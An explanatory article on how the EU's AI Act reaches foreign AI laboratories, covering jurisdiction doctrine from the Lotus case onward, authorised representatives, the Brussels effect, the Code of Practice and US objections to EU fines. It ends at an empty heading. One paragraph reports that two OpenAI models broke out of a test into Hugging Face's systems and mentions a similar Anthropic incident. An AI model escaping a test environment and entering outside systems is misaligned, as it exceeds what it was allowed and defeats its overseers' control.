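# Regulating AI laboratories based in another country: sovereignty conflicts and the EU's enforcement options

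## Where the laboratories are, and how far a state's authority reaches

Regulating AI laboratories based in another country raises problems of international law and trade policy. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the most capable AI models, and people almost everywhere use them. A government elsewhere that wants safety rules for these models has to regulate firms whose offices, staff and computers are outside its territory. The European Union (EU) does so through the AI Act, a law in force since August 2024. Under international law, the EU's authority to write such rules is quite different from its authority to make a firm in California obey them.

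### The models and the AI Act

The rules concern foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks, such as answering questions, writing software or running an automated assistant. The AI Act calls them general-purpose AI models. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a law firm's briefing, a model meets the legal definition if it shows significant generality, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into various downstream systems. Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission, the EU's executive, added more concrete criteria in its guidance. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), these are more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) of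 training and an ability to produce text, speech, images or video.

The Act has a stricter category for the most capable models, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The risks that concern the Commission include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over the model, cyber offence and harmful manipulation (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). Providers must evaluate these models, deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the Commission and guard against theft (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). Companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day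 are called frontier laboratories, and most of them have at least one model in this category.

The duties began on 2 August 2025. Models on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the European Commission's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) explains. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, when the article on fines took effect. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, sent its first formal requests for information by the end of that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

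### Who trains them, and where

Developers in the United States released 50 notable models in 2025, developers in China 30 and developers in South Korea 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Europe produced two, one French and one British. Four firms account for 49 of the year's 95 models: OpenAI with 19, Google with 12, Alibaba with 11 and Anthropic with 7. These counts depend on the judgment of researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, who pick the "notable" models by hand for their performance, historical importance or citations. A model counts for a country if at least one author works at an institution there. The company tally lists models from London-based DeepMind under Google.

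Computing power, or compute, is a second measure, and a better one for the biggest models because training at the frontier requires a great deal of it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. An earlier Epoch AI survey of large chip clusters, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%, with Germany, Japan and France in marginal roles. Figures for the EU as a whole are harder to find. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart in a bank's weekly bulletin that draws on Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the EU's share under 5%, but this is reliable only as an order of magnitude. Compute used for training is even more concentrated, with the United States and China accounting for nearly all of it in Dror Poleg's chart of the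 models in Epoch AI's database.

A regulator has to consider both where AI chips are located and who owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI elsewhere suggests may supply about a third of China's compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total on the same date, counting their chips in all countries. European police and courts can reach a data centre that an American firm runs in Europe, whoever owns the chips, but the people who decide what runs on it may all be in Seattle.

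The main European exception is Mistral, a company in Paris. The Star lists it beside Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the makers of foundation models. Epoch AI records plans for a one-gigawatt campus in France that Mistral would use, with close to 500,000 chips in a first phase planned for 2028. French inspectors would not have to act abroad to see Mistral's records, as they would for almost every other frontier laboratory.

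### What a state may do beyond its border

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its own territory and its independence from other states' authority. A laboratory's home state is where it has its seat, staff and management. A regulating state applies its own law to a laboratory based elsewhere. The EU can act as a regulating state, although it is not a state itself, because its members have given it the power to legislate for their common market.

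International lawyers divide a state's authority over people and conduct, called its jurisdiction, into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules that cover given people or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority of a state's courts to hear and decide cases. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance by search, seizure, blocking or arrest. A parliament can pass a law about conduct in another country, but enforcing it requires officials to act in a particular place, which may be in that country's territory.

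The classic authority for this difference is the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* ran into a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas off Mytilene, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish police asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him. A criminal court convicted him of manslaughter and sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. The Turkish captain received a slightly heavier sentence. France protested, and the two governments agreed to put the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

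France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed it to try a foreigner for an act on a foreign ship. Turkey replied that it needed no permission as long as no rule forbade the trial. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey, by its president's casting vote. The court said that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. Inside its own territory, however, a state may apply its laws, and open its courts, to people, property and acts abroad, and international law leaves it "a wide measure of discretion" in doing so. Lawyers have since read the judgment as distinguishing enforcement, which stops at the border, from lawmaking and judging, which may cover matters abroad, though the judges did not use these labels.

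States later reversed the result for collisions by treaty, so today only the flag state or the officer's own state could prosecute someone in Lieutenant Demons's position. Many lawyers also think the Court's second proposition was too permissive, and that a state should have to show a real connection with whatever it regulates. The first proposition, the ban on exercising power in another state's territory, has faced no comparable challenge.

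Territory is the oldest basis for a real connection between a state and an act. Under the principle of territoriality, a state governs what happens on its soil, but this is hard to apply to acts that begin in one place and end in another. In the *Lotus* case, France argued that the offence was French because Demons had made his mistake on a French ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice answered that the deaths had occurred on the Turkish vessel, which the law treated like Turkish territory. It added that courts in many countries, including France, regard an offence as committed at home if one of its elements, "and more especially its effects", took place there. The court declined to base its decision on the victims' nationality. It also addressed the objection that nobody on the *Lotus* had meant to harm anyone on the *Boz-Kourt*. The judges observed that the law punishes manslaughter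 for its result, and they knew of no international rule that required Turkey to see the offence differently.

The effects doctrine goes further, holding that a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory, even where no element of the offence took place there. American judges did much to develop it. In 1945 a federal appeals court, in a case against the Aluminum Company of America, applied US competition law to agreements that foreign companies had made abroad, because the companies had intended to affect imports into the United States and had done so. European governments objected to this kind of reach for decades. The doctrine's weakness is that almost everything in a connected economy has some effect almost everywhere, so its limits depend heavily on how "substantial" is interpreted.

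### A laboratory in California, a user in Lyon

Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a model and runs it on servers in Texas. (This arrangement is ordinary; Epoch AI lists a large site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses.) A subscriber in Lyon asks the model whether she can take two medicines together. The answer is wrong, she acts on it, and she ends up in hospital.

Several legislatures may make rules for what happened. The United States and California may both do so because the company designed and tested the model there. Texas has a weaker claim, because the computation that produced the answer ran there. France may legislate because the injury happened in Lyon. On the reasoning about manslaughter in the *Lotus* case, it may do so even though the company never wished her any harm. Her nationality doesn't matter either, since a Japanese tourist in Lyon would have suffered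 the same injury. The EU has a further basis because the company chose to sell there, and the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established (Article 2, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). No general rule of international law ranks these claims, and the company may owe duties under all of them at once.

The choice of court is almost as wide. The subscriber can sue in France, because the French procedural code lets victims sue where the damage occurred, or in California, where the company has its seat. The terms of service may well include a clause naming the Californian courts, but a French judge would decide under French and EU law whether it binds a consumer.

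If the subscriber wins in Lyon and the company does not pay, a French bailiff can seize any bank account or office equipment the company has in Paris, but not its accounts in San Francisco. To collect from those, she needs a Californian court to recognise the French judgment. If it does, the sheriff who collects the money acts under Californian authority. A company with customers but no property in France is in roughly the position Lieutenant Demons would have been in had the *Lotus* turned round and sailed home. Turkey would have had the same right to try him, but he would not have been there to stand trial.

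National borders limit inspection more than any other part of enforcement. Unless the United States consents, French or EU officials may not enter the San Francisco office, copy files from the servers in Texas or compel an engineer there to answer questions. American authorities can do all of these things under their own law. A written EU demand for documents is an intermediate case, because the company receives it in California but the EU can enforce a penalty for ignoring it only against the company's business or property in Europe.

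States' claims to authority overlap heavily in making rules, considerably in hearing cases, and hardly at all in using force. Much of the overlap is harmless because a company can usually satisfy two safety rules by obeying the stricter one. Conflicts arise when one state requires what another forbids, for instance if a French court orders a company to produce records that an American statute requires it to keep confidential.

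### Intrusion and dependence

An outside regulator can intrude on the home state even if it never sends an officer abroad. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a laboratory will usually build one and sell it everywhere. If the EU sets conditions on how the laboratory tests that model, engineers in San Francisco change their work, and users in Ohio get a product shaped by a European decision they had no vote in. The home state may also see the laboratory as a strategic asset and the documents a foreign regulator requests as secrets.

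Leaving the matter to the home state also takes away some of the affected state's control over its own security, even if no one enters its territory. If an American company's model helps someone attack a hospital network in Lyon, France has to deal with the consequences. But whether anyone tested the model for that ability beforehand will have depended on American law and the company's own policy, and French voters control neither.

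In July 2026, for example, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, was angry that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. But Commission officials said that OpenAI had informed them before going public, as had Anthropic after a similar incident of its own, according to a Financial Express article based on Reuters reporting. Even if the officials are right, the Commission was in a weak position, because its enforcement powers had not yet begun and it relied on what the two American companies chose to tell it.

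## The case for the regulating state: whoever serves a market must obey its law

Defenders of the AI Act think a regulator responsible for some 450 million people should not have to rely on what foreign companies volunteer. Their argument starts from an ordinary rule of trade, under which a Californian toymaker that ships to Germany must meet European toy safety rules. Few people would say that this puts a foreign government in charge of a factory in California, because the toymaker can still sell Americans whatever American law allows.

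On this view, the EU can fairly require a foreign AI company to obey its law because the company chose to enter the EU market. The company's duties begin when it offers a model in the EU, a French competitor bears the same duties, and a company that dislikes them can stay out of the market. Ho-Dac (2024) argues in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* that the Act had to cover foreign companies to keep competition in the AI industry fair and to protect the rights of people in the EU. A law for European developers alone would have burdened Mistral while exempting its larger foreign competitors, and it would not have covered most of the models that Europeans use.

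Mistral, a European developer, becomes subject to the strictest rules at the same amount of computation as OpenAI. Because so few European developers are at the frontier, these rules still fall mostly on foreign companies, and a critic may suspect a trade barrier.

### Entry into the market

Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act applies a provider's duties when it places a model on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the text, shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this wording. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, so a free chatbot counts.

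In its guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) lists the usual ways to place a model on the European market, including an interface that customers' software can call, a cloud service, a public download, a chatbot on a website, an app in an app store and a copy on a customer's own machines. A laboratory that offers a model to European customers in any of these ways has entered the market, even if it has no office, server or employee in Europe.

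Resellers are a harder case. Suppose an American laboratory licenses its model to a company in Brazil, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Spain. The laboratory has sold nothing in Europe, but in the Commission's view the model enters the EU market with the app, and the laboratory is its provider unless it has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the Brazilian company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

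A laboratory that wants to stay outside EU law must therefore act, presumably by adding a term to its licence and blocking European accounts. This slightly weakens the argument that laboratories choose to come under EU law, because one that does nothing may come under it through a customer's decision. The laboratory could reply that it doesn't meet the definition, because it never supplied anything for use on the EU market. The guidelines would not settle the dispute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that they are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

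The Act goes further for AI systems, meaning finished applications rather than the models inside them. Article 2(1)(c) covers a company abroad if someone uses its system's output in the EU. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) gives the example of a credit score that a company generates in Lagos or Nairobi and a European lender relies on. That company may never have offered its software in Europe, and Ho-Dac doubts that providers can foresee when the rule will apply to them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says the output rule covers general-purpose models too, but the text of Article 2(1)(c) mentions only AI systems. The EU therefore has to base its jurisdiction over frontier models on their entry into its market, which is also easier to defend.

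### A representative inside the EU

A foreign provider has one duty that Mistral does not, which is to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it places a model on the market (Article 54, reprinted in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, gives the AI Office the information it needs to verify compliance on reasoned request, and cooperates in any action the Office takes over the model. The mandate must also let the AI Office deal with the representative instead of the provider. The Office can therefore get documents from a representative inside the EU without exercising any power in the provider's home country.

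If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. This gives the Office an early warning from someone who has seen the files, but the EU can lose its local contact just as a dispute begins. The representative also need not own anything worth seizing, and the Act's fines for these models fall on the provider. *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act*, an overview by the law firm William Fry, therefore goes too far in saying that the rules on representatives ensure that someone within EU jurisdiction is always accountable.

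A provider of a free and open-source model needs no representative in the EU if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if the provider publishes the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. This exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. A Chinese developer can therefore release a small model on these terms without a representative, but needs one to release a frontier model.

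Foreign companies already had this kind of duty under EU laws on data protection, online platforms, cybersecurity and medical devices, among others (Friedl, 2025).

South Korea has a similar rule. Its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4 applies the act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Article 36 requires larger AI companies with no address or office in Korea to appoint a domestic representative in writing and report the appointment to the Minister of Science and ICT. A government decree sets the size thresholds, which the late 2025 draft put at a trillion won of annual revenue (roughly 700 million dollars), ten billion won of revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea.

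The Korean representative submits the results of the safety measures that the law requires for the largest models. It also handles requests to the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as "high-impact", the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk category. If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, Korean law treats the foreign company as the offender, which Article 54 does not spell out. The penalty for failing to appoint a representative is small, at most 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars).

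Korea's example carries some legal weight because customary international law develops from what states do and accept as lawful. Korea, an American ally with its own AI developers, has claimed authority over foreign companies on much the same ground as the EU.

### What the European court has allowed

The Court of Justice accepted the basic argument in the 1988 *Wood Pulp* case. Foreign producers had coordinated their prices outside Europe, but the court held that they had put the agreement into practice in Europe by selling there, so European competition law applied. A foreign AI laboratory that sells subscriptions in Lyon is in much the same position.

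*Intel v Commission*, decided in 2017, concerned sales further away. In 2009 the Commission had fined the American chipmaker 1.06 billion euros for conduct that included paying computer makers to favour its processors over those of its competitor AMD. Intel objected to the part of the case about Lenovo, a Chinese company that took delivery of the processors in China. The court applied what lawyers call the qualified effects test. EU competition law covers conduct abroad if it is foreseeable that the conduct will have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, and probable effects are enough. Nor would the judges consider the Lenovo agreements in isolation, since Intel's overall strategy was to keep Lenovo notebooks with AMD processors off the market everywhere, including Europe. (They sent the case back on another point, and a lower EU court annulled the fine in 2022, but the test survived.)

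A laboratory that opens its service to French customers would easily meet this test. The test is harder to apply to a laboratory that stays out of Europe but whose model does harm there anyway, for instance because criminals elsewhere use it against a hospital in Lyon. The damage might well be foreseeable and substantial, but it is doubtful whether it is "immediate" when it depends on a criminal's decision. *Intel* was also a competition case, so it offers only an analogy, and a ruling by the EU's own court on the EU's own reach does not bind the United States. American judges have little basis for calling the ruling extreme, however, since an American court reached a similar result in the Aluminum Company case seventy years earlier.

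The court was more restrained in *Google v CNIL* in 2019. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, had ordered Google to honour requests to remove links about a person from search results on all its sites worldwide. Google removed the links only from its European sites and offered to block them for people searching from the country concerned, and the CNIL fined it 100,000 euros. The court found that EU law did not require worldwide removal. Google had to remove the links from its sites for all member states and, where necessary, seriously discourage users in the EU from reaching them through its other sites.

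The reasoning matters more for AI than the result. The judges thought that the EU legislature had the power to require worldwide removal, because a link opened abroad can harm a person in Europe. But many countries have no right to have links removed, or balance it differently against access to information, and nothing in the law showed that the legislature had meant to impose the European balance on them. An EU law therefore governs what people abroad receive only if it makes that clear. Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act makes clear that the Act covers providers abroad, but it does not require them to give Americans the same model as Europeans.

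In a 2014 article, *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law*, the legal scholar Joanne Scott distinguished extraterritorial measures from "territorial extension". An extraterritorial measure imposes duties on someone who has no relevant connection with the regulator's territory. Under territorial extension, a connection such as a sale or a landing triggers the rule, but the regulator must take account of conduct abroad to apply it. Scott found that the EU very rarely adopts extraterritorial measures but often uses territorial extension, as when it charged airlines that used European airports for emissions from the whole flight.

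The AI Act's rules for models are an example of what Scott calls territorial extension. They apply when a model is supplied in the EU, but compliance depends partly on how the laboratory trained and tested the model in its home country. Because supply creates a connection to the EU, the EU is not legislating for people with no connection to it. Critics can still object that a small connection brings a large burden, and Scott observed that the EU uses territorial extension to influence the law of other countries.

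### The Brussels effect

EU rules often spread to other countries even when the EU claims no legal authority there. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. Global companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. She set out five conditions for the effect. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move out of the regulator's reach, and it must be hard to make different versions of the product for different markets.

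For frontier models, the EU meets the condition of market size, since it has one of the world's largest groups of wealthy consumers and businesses. Its rules are also strict, at least on paper, because they require evaluations and incident reports for the most capable models. Regulatory capacity is the weakest of the five conditions. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human oversight) takes deep technical expertise and costly institutions, which governments struggle to provide. The AI Office has to judge evaluations that the laboratories designed and ran.

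A laboratory cannot escape the Act by relocating. A bank can avoid some taxes by moving its headquarters, but a laboratory that moved from San Francisco to Singapore would have the same obligations under the Act, because its customers would still be in the EU. Its only options would be to stop serving those customers or to delay releasing products to them. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) add a related condition, that demand should not fall much when compliance makes a product more expensive or worse, since companies would be more willing to leave a smaller European market.

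Whether a laboratory can make a separate version of a model for Europe depends on the rule. It is very unlikely to train a second frontier model for Europe. When it runs an evaluation to satisfy the EU, it also learns about the model it sells in the United States, and anyone can read a training data summary that it publishes for Europeans. Siegmann and Anderljung call a change to a fundamental feature early in development "early forking", and expect it to make separate versions expensive. But filters, features, release dates and terms of service are decided later and can differ by country at little cost, and the laboratory can send a confidential report to the AI Office alone. The Brussels effect should therefore be strong for training and testing and weak for the finished service.

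Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the draft Act had no rules for foundation models. They suggested that lawmakers might add some, which happened, and that developers might want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default. They expected the Brussels effect to be most likely for applications that the Act classes as high-risk (5 to 15% of the EU's AI market, by the estimate they used), and especially at large American technology companies. Nobody can test that prediction yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. They also thought other countries would probably copy parts of the law. Korea's statute fits that prediction, but imitation explains only part of it, because Korean legislators were working on AI bills before the EU had finished its own law.

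### Who signed the Code of Practice

For frontier models, the best evidence for this position so far is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which thirteen independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, detail how a provider can meet the AI Act's duties. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and those that decline do not get the legal certainty that signatories do, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explains.

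Kroet (2025) counted some 26 companies among the first signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed while warning of unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

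Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. The Decoder reports that the company called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of signatories, and the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as companies that have not signed. None of these companies has broken the law by not signing, since a provider may prove compliance by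 other means.

The signatures are good evidence that most American laboratories expected the Act to bind them and preferred a known way of complying. The EU also made signing attractive. Bertuzzi notes that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and the AI Office promised to treat them as acting in good faith during the first year even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but Meta's refusal shows that a large company could decline by giving up these advantages.

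The signatures are weaker evidence of the Brussels effect. A company can sign and still apply the commitments only to what it sells in Europe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also published their own safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, before the Code existed, and parts of its safety chapter resemble them, so some of the influence ran from the companies to the EU. The Code's main contribution in such cases was to turn a policy that a company could drop at any time into a recognised way of meeting a legal duty.

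### Rules without a vote

If the Brussels effect works as Bradford describes, billions of people, including the user in Ohio, use products that follow European rules they had no vote on, and companies abroad must obey those rules or give up a large market. The objection is strongest for small companies outside the United States. Okoro and Radeljić studied the Act's consequences for South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, and found that it can affect organisations there even where it does not legally apply. A European customer may write audit rights and reporting duties into a contract, or refuse to do business without evidence of AI governance. Compliance guidance is often written for companies with specialist legal and technical staff, whom a small lender in Nairobi may not have.

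Defenders of the Act reply that somebody always lives under rules they had no vote on. If the EU held back, the woman in Lyon would be in that position, because she would depend on American law or, where no American law applies, on the laboratory's own policy. Her own legislature has the better claim to set the conditions for what companies sell her. The companies also have some say. The Commission consulted model providers and others for a month in 2025 before issuing its guidelines, and a provider can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

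This reply works well against a frontier laboratory with lobbyists and lawyers in Brussels, but less well against the lender in Nairobi, which has neither, and it does not help the user in Ohio. The EU can say that its law never required her product to change and that the laboratory chose to build a single version. But the case for the Brussels effect assumes that building two versions is too expensive, which leaves the laboratory little choice.

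The EU has reduced this problem in other fields by accepting foreign rules as equivalent to its own. For example, it lets personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy laws it considers adequate. Article 2 of the AI Act contains no such exception for a laboratory that already meets equally strict rules at home.

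## The case for the home state: Washington's objections and Beijing's

The United States and China both object to foreign rules for their technology companies, but on different grounds. Washington argues mainly that European rules treat American firms unfairly. Beijing accepts that each state may decide which digital services its public can use, but objects when a foreign authority demands information that a company keeps in China.

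### The memorandum on "overseas extortion"

President Trump set out the American position in *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (2025), a White House memorandum to his trade and finance officials. He accused foreign governments of exerting "extraterritorial authority" over American companies and of taking revenue that should benefit Americans. His examples included taxes on digital services, rules that burden American companies more than local ones, limits on sending data across borders, and fees for using telecom networks. He wrote that all of these "violate American sovereignty" and expose sensitive information to "potentially hostile foreign regulators".

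The memorandum commits the administration to respond, with measures such as tariffs, whenever a foreign government imposes a burden that is discriminatory, disproportionate or meant to transfer money or intellectual property out of American companies. It also orders officials to investigate whether any EU or British practice pushes American companies to run their products in ways that undermine free speech.

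The memorandum does not mention AI, but its terms are broad enough to cover it. Officials must consider any foreign regulation that could inhibit the "growth or intended operation" of American companies, and any that could make a company put its intellectual property at risk. An American laboratory could argue that the AI Act's documentation duties do both.

American diplomats soon applied the argument to AI. In the spring of 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft Code of Practice, according to The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). A year later Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, said that repealing a different law, the Digital Markets Act, would remedy "90 percent of issues" in speeding up American and European progress in AI (Broadband Breakfast, *U.S. Official to Europe*, 2026).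 That act restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors and combine their users' data.

The US trade representative's office and Congress have concentrated on platforms. In December 2025 the office accused European regulators of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" (Fortune, 2025). When the Commission fined Google 890 million euros in July 2026, the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said two other recent decisions against the company amounted to "de facto forced technology transfer" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). Members of Congress had just urged the president to open a trade investigation (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026), and the president announced one the day after the fine.

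The claim about sovereignty is weak under international law, because the EU does not exercise power on American soil when it fines a company for what it sells in Europe. The United States also claims similar authority under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which allows an American court to order an American provider to hand over data stored in Dublin or Frankfurt. The complaint about fairness deserves more attention, because a state can have the right to regulate foreign companies and still discriminate against them.

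### Do the rules single out American firms?

Stanciuc reports that the lawmakers named Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon as companies that the EU's platform laws disproportionately affect. ITIF's *The EU’s Latest Google Fine Confirms the DMA Was Built to Target* (2026), from a Washington think tank that opposes the Digital Markets Act, goes further, calling the law an "extractive mechanism". The Commission could not fine the provider of an AI model before August 2026, so evidence on whether the EU singles out American firms has to come from its enforcement of other laws. The largest European fines on technology companies have gone to American firms, but companies from elsewhere have also received large fines.

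| Company and home | Fine | Year | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, United States | €2.95 billion | 2025 | Favouring its own advertising technology |
| Meta, United States | €1.2 billion | 2023 | Sending Europeans' personal data to the United States |
| Daimler, Germany | €1.01 billion | 2016 | Fixing truck prices with competitors |
| Google, United States | €890 million | 2026 | Digital Markets Act |
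| TikTok, Chinese-owned | €530 million | 2025 | Giving staff in China access to Europeans' data, and not telling users clearly |
| Apple, United States | €500 million | 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta, United States | €200 million | 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| X, United States | €120 million | 2025 | Digital Services Act |

A list like this can't show discrimination by itself. If American companies run most of the large platforms in Europe, even a neutral regulator will fine mostly American companies. The German broadcaster DW describes the EU as trying to rein in a sector in which American and Chinese firms hold the largest market shares. To find unequal treatment, one has to compare companies covered by the same law or companies that committed the same breach.

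The first comparison uses the Digital Markets Act, which applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms exceed thresholds such as 45 million monthly users in the EU. By 2024 the Commission had named seven: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese company ByteDance and Booking, which is based in Amsterdam but has an American parent. Leaving Booking aside as ambiguous, five of the other six are American. ITIF lists three companies as having paid fines under the law, Apple, Meta and Google, all of them American. If the Commission had picked three of those six companies at random, all three would have been American half the time. The fines are therefore compatible with discrimination, but they would also be unsurprising without it.

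Critics have a better argument about the thresholds, because the legislators who set them knew which companies would exceed them. Andreas Schwab, the German member of the European Parliament who steered the law through, told the Financial Times in 2021 that it should start with the biggest companies and not include a European one "just to please" President Biden. This could be an admission that he had American companies in mind, or a refusal to regulate a smaller company for the sake of appearances.

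The closest pair for the second comparison is Meta and TikTok. The Irish data protection authority supervises both, and it fined both for sending Europeans' data to countries where the law did not protect it well enough. TikTok's fine was 530 million euros, of which 485 million was for the transfers to China. Meta's fine was more than twice as large, about 1% of its worldwide revenue the year before. ByteDance does not publish full accounts, but based on press estimates, TikTok's whole fine was under 0.5% of ByteDance's revenue.

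This gives the American complaint some support, but there are only two cases, and the breaches differed in scale and duration. The Irish authority had not wanted to fine Meta, and did so because the other European data protection authorities overruled it. In another respect, the EU treated the United States more favorably than China. Two months after Meta's fine, it approved a new arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, and China has no similar arrangement.

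The Commission answers that its technology rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", as TechInformed reports. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, the Commission also points out that American companies brought some of the complaints against Google and Apple and benefit when it rules against the two firms. CEPA adds that members of Congress have proposed a similar law on app stores. A German authority that wanted to help German firms would gain little from a decision that mainly benefited other companies in California.

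The charge of favouring European companies is harder to make against the AI Act, which applies the same computation threshold to Mistral and OpenAI. European governments did try to protect Mistral during the Act's negotiation. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. But the change would have helped every developer, including American ones.

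Some of what Washington calls discrimination is only the cost of rules that treat all firms alike. ICLE, an American research centre critical of EU regulation, told the US trade representative that the AI Act and several other EU laws each cost major American technology firms over $100 million a year, or probably will. Even if that estimate is right, a European competitor of the same size would face the same expense. *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, objects that the office's annual list of trade barriers has for years included policies that do not explicitly discriminate.

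### Do fines work as a tax?

Greer calculated that the EU's fines on Google add up to over 2% of the EU's budget, more than many member states contribute. The figure is about right for the fines of September 2025 and July 2026, which total 3.84 billion euros against an annual budget of roughly 190 billion. ITIF also counts a 4.1 billion euro penalty that the EU's top court recently upheld, but the Commission imposed it in 2018.

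Fines do benefit European governments, because a final fine goes into the EU budget and lowers member states' contributions accordingly. Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, quotes the French minister for Europe, Benjamin Haddad, as calling a Google fine "a new revenue stream". If he said that, he gave Washington good reason to suspect that the fines are meant to raise money.

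A fine still differs from a tax because a company can avoid it by obeying the law and can have it annulled. EU judges annulled the Intel fine in 2022 and a Google fine of 1.49 billion euros in 2024. A digital services tax is due every year, however well the company behaves. Calling the fines a tax would be fair if the rules were so vague that a large company could not tell how to comply, because fines would then be a regular cost of doing business in Europe. Meta makes a similar complaint about the Code of Practice, which it considers legally uncertain. If the first AI Act fines punish conduct that the Commission had never clearly prohibited, the companies will have a good case for calling them a tax.

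### American speech

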